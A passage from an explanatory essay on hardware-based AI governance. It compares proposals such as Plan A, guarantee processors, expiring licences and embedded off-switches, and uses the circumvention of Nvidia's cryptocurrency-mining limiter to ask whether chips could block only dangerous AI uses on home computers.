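Even if the estimate is right, it concerns training, and misuse requires only running a model that someone else has trained. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, in the training data, while running the model takes about 2 per parameter for each token of the reply. For a model with N parameters, 10 trillion tokens of training data and a reply of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is

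(6 × N × 10¹³) ÷ (2 × N × 10³) = 3 × 10¹⁰.

Training the model takes as much computation as writing 30 billion replies, so a home computer that could not feasibly train a frontier model can still run a model that answers harmful questions all day.

Another of Plan A's rules would affect local models much more. After 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models. Officials wouldn't search anyone's computer for old ones, so people could keep using every model released before the ban. But those models would fall further behind new ones each year, and a locked device would protect a lead of years instead of months. Plan A also calls for consumer AI services to retain no data. Under both rules, most people would use new models through such services, which is close to the third part of the proposal for AI-access devices.

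Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom but suspects it may matter less than it seems. Training a leading open-weight model already costs more than $100 million. If the cost reaches $10 billion by 2030, companies may stop giving the models away whether or not a law forbids it.

### Guarantee processors and expiring licences

Other proposals would build the enforcement into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second chip, called a guarantee processor. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read everything that goes in or out. It can sign statements about the work, such as that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, without revealing the model. It can also enforce rules, for example by blocking a training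 run that exceeds a limit.

If sensors detect tampering, the enclosure wipes the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The design would be open source so that rival governments could audit it. The guarantee processor could also require a firmware update about every three months and stop the AI chip if none arrived.

That rule deals with an owner who declines updates, which secure boot on a phone doesn't. Licences can work in the same way. An owner could block a shutdown command from reaching the chip, so Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable remote off-switch. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of separate "security blocks" in each chip, each of which checks the licence's signature. A random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. The large number of blocks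 is meant to protect against physical attacks. The attack on the Xbox One needed only two well-timed faults, and an attack on this design should need far more, unless one disturbance can defeat many blocks at once.

Petrie and colleagues don't expect their system to control small computers. They write that restricting small-scale computation is "largely futile" because people with bad intentions can nearly always find unrestricted hardware, and they suggest letting small groups of chips run without a licence. They also accept that a chip can't detect what its owner does with the results.

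One proposed form of release falls between an open-weight model and one that stays on the company's server. A developer could encrypt a model so that it runs only on approved chips, with its safeguards, including a filter for harmful requests, in place. The customer could use the model privately on their own premises but couldn't copy it or remove the filter. Home use would require manufacturers to put guarantee processors in consumer graphics cards, and the filter would still have to recognise harmful requests.

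Gomes is more interested in the wide distribution of models, and argues for hardware controls as an alternative to restricting open weights. Anyone could have the weights, but chips would attest to the work they did and limit unattested work. If countries without large data centres lose access to open-weight models, Gomes expects people there to turn to unofficial tools and foreign providers that are harder to supervise.

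| Proposal | Main target | Could it reach consumer goods? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Chip factories and data centres | Yes, if consumer production is heading for about twice its current level |
| Flexible guarantees | Chips for the most advanced AI | Not as planned; small groups of chips could be exempt |
| Embedded off-switches | AI accelerators, the specialised chips in data centres | Not as planned, though the blocks use standard circuits |
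| *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* | Large-scale training, through reports on workloads and on how chips connect | Not as planned |
| Gomes's hardware controls | Chips that train or run open-weight models | Yes, because home computers run such models |

Hardware controls on AI chips could technically be used outside data centres too. Keep the Future Human, which argues for such controls, compares them with the hardware behind secure boot on phones. The controls could limit where a chip works, which other chips it connects to and how much computation it does.

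Controls built into new chips would not change the chips that people already own. Suppose every new graphics card has controls, and 15% of the old cards go out of use each year. After five years, 44% of the old cards (0.85⁵) would still be in use, and after ten years, 20% would be. The 15% is invented, but any realistic figure would leave many unrestricted cards in use for years, and each could run any open-weight model that fit in its memory.

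### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has tried to stop people from using its consumer graphics cards to mine cryptocurrency. Miners use computers to repeat a particular calculation, for which a cryptocurrency network pays them in coins. In early 2021, gamers were struggling to buy cards because miners wanted them too. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for Nvidia's new RTX 3060 card (the software through which a computer controls it) would recognise the calculation for Ethereum, a popular cryptocurrency, and roughly halve the card's mining speed. Nvidia also introduced separate processors for miners, so it had a commercial reason to keep the two markets apart.

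Nvidia expected the limit to hold. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, the company relied on a secure exchange between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware to prevent owners from using an altered driver.

Less than a month after the launch, Nvidia itself defeated the limit by releasing a test driver that lacked part of the limiting code. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the cards accepted this driver because it had Nvidia's genuine signature. The driver had no expiry date, and Nvidia couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. Some protection remained because the driver was for Windows, and large mining businesses preferred Linux. Other checks also stayed in place, such as one for the slow connection typical of mining machines.

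Nvidia then made new cards refuse the faulty driver. According to *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (Smith, 2021), Nvidia probably blew fuses in the new chips to make them require newer firmware, which in turn required a newer driver. This method resembles Android's rollback counter, and it did not affect cards that Nvidia had already sold.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 25, 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale with the limit |
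| March 2021 | Nvidia releases the faulty driver |
| May 2021 | Nvidia ships corrected RTX 3060s and extends the limit to other cards |
| August 2021 | Mining software restores about 70% of full speed |
| May 7, 2022 | The mining company NiceHash announces a full unlock for some cards |
| Later in May 2022 | NiceHash restores 90% of full speed on cards with the third version of the limit |
| Late 2022 | Nvidia's new drivers stop applying the limit |

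Wccftech gives the date of the 70% unlock, and The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) gives the date of the full unlock. Before the full unlock, miners could use a card's full capacity only by mining two cryptocurrencies at once, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*. By the end of May 2022, NiceHash said it had unlocked every RTX 30 card either fully or to 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

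Nvidia ended the limit because demand from miners collapsed when Ethereum changed to a system that doesn't use mining. Shilov (2022), in *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*, judged that the limit had made the cards somewhat less appealing to miners despite the unlocks. That was a fair result, since the limit only had to make mining less profitable for a while.

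A limit on AI misuse would be harder to design than Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining. Every Ethereum miner had to run the same public calculation because the network rejected any other result, so Nvidia had a fixed pattern to look for. People who run AI models can change the software in any way that still produces useful answers. Slowing the card would also achieve much less. A miner at half speed earned half as much while still paying for electricity, but a fraudster whose model takes ten seconds instead of five to write a message loses little.

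### Whether a chip can block only dangerous work

Alexander argues that critics greatly exaggerate the effect of Plan A on ordinary people. He compares its rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register, keep records and accept inspections, which is a nuisance for doctors and patients, but a month's supply still costs about $14 and most people never notice the system. He guesses that the chip rules would raise prices by a few percent, while the same computing power gets about 30% cheaper each year. He adds that the US government introduced several similar checks on chipmakers and their customers in January 2026, and hardly anyone objected.

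This is convincing for the plan's first stage, which doesn't regulate home computers, but many of the replies concern the later stage. In the Astral Codex Ten discussion, one reader feared hardware that restricts what its owner may do, and had already chosen another company's graphics cards over Nvidia's because of the mining limit. Another asked how a chip could block AI while still drawing games, since both consist largely of multiplying and adding grids of numbers.

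Other readers answered that regulators can tell AI chips apart from other chips because they are specialised enough, and that banning them would make training much more expensive. The gap between AI chips and consumer chips may be narrower than those readers assumed. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the policy institute IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as consumer ones in 2025, and that high-end consumer chips cost less than a tenth as much. It also warned that chip designers could get round almost any precise technical definition by making a product that falls just outside it, and advised the US government to keep asking whether a chip was designed or marketed for data centres.

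Limiting the connections between chips looks like a more promising way to hinder large-scale training than limiting their arithmetic. Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that exchange data very quickly. Games on a single card don't need those connections, so a manufacturer could restrict them without affecting the card's graphics. This wouldn't prevent local misuse, because someone running a 40-billion-parameter model on one card doesn't need the connections either.

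A restriction on memory would directly affect local models, but also people who edit video or run scientific simulations, and smaller models would keep improving. The remaining option is a chip that inspects the work and runs only approved models. This would make every powerful home computer a locked device, and owners could no longer freely modify a model or write a new one. Whoever kept the list of approved models would have great power over research and business.

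The blogger thedavidsj, who helped lead the technical advice to the US government on chip export controls, spent many months looking for a less intrusive mechanism. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* concludes that no known method blocks only the excessively risky uses while preserving privacy and freedom for nearly all the others. The post rejects the common comparison with uranium. Inspectors can watch a nuclear power station without watching the people who use its electricity, but an AI chip is itself the general-purpose product, so controlling its use means supervising its users. The post accepts some export controls and customer checks, but warns that a stricter system could help an authoritarian government make its power permanent.

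One expert's unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no such mechanism exists. But even Petrie and colleagues, who want hardware controls, place their hopes in rules about computations that are technically distinct, such as very large training runs. Answering the nurse's question is not technically distinct from answering the poisoner's, and a local model can do both on a card that its owner bought years before any such rule.
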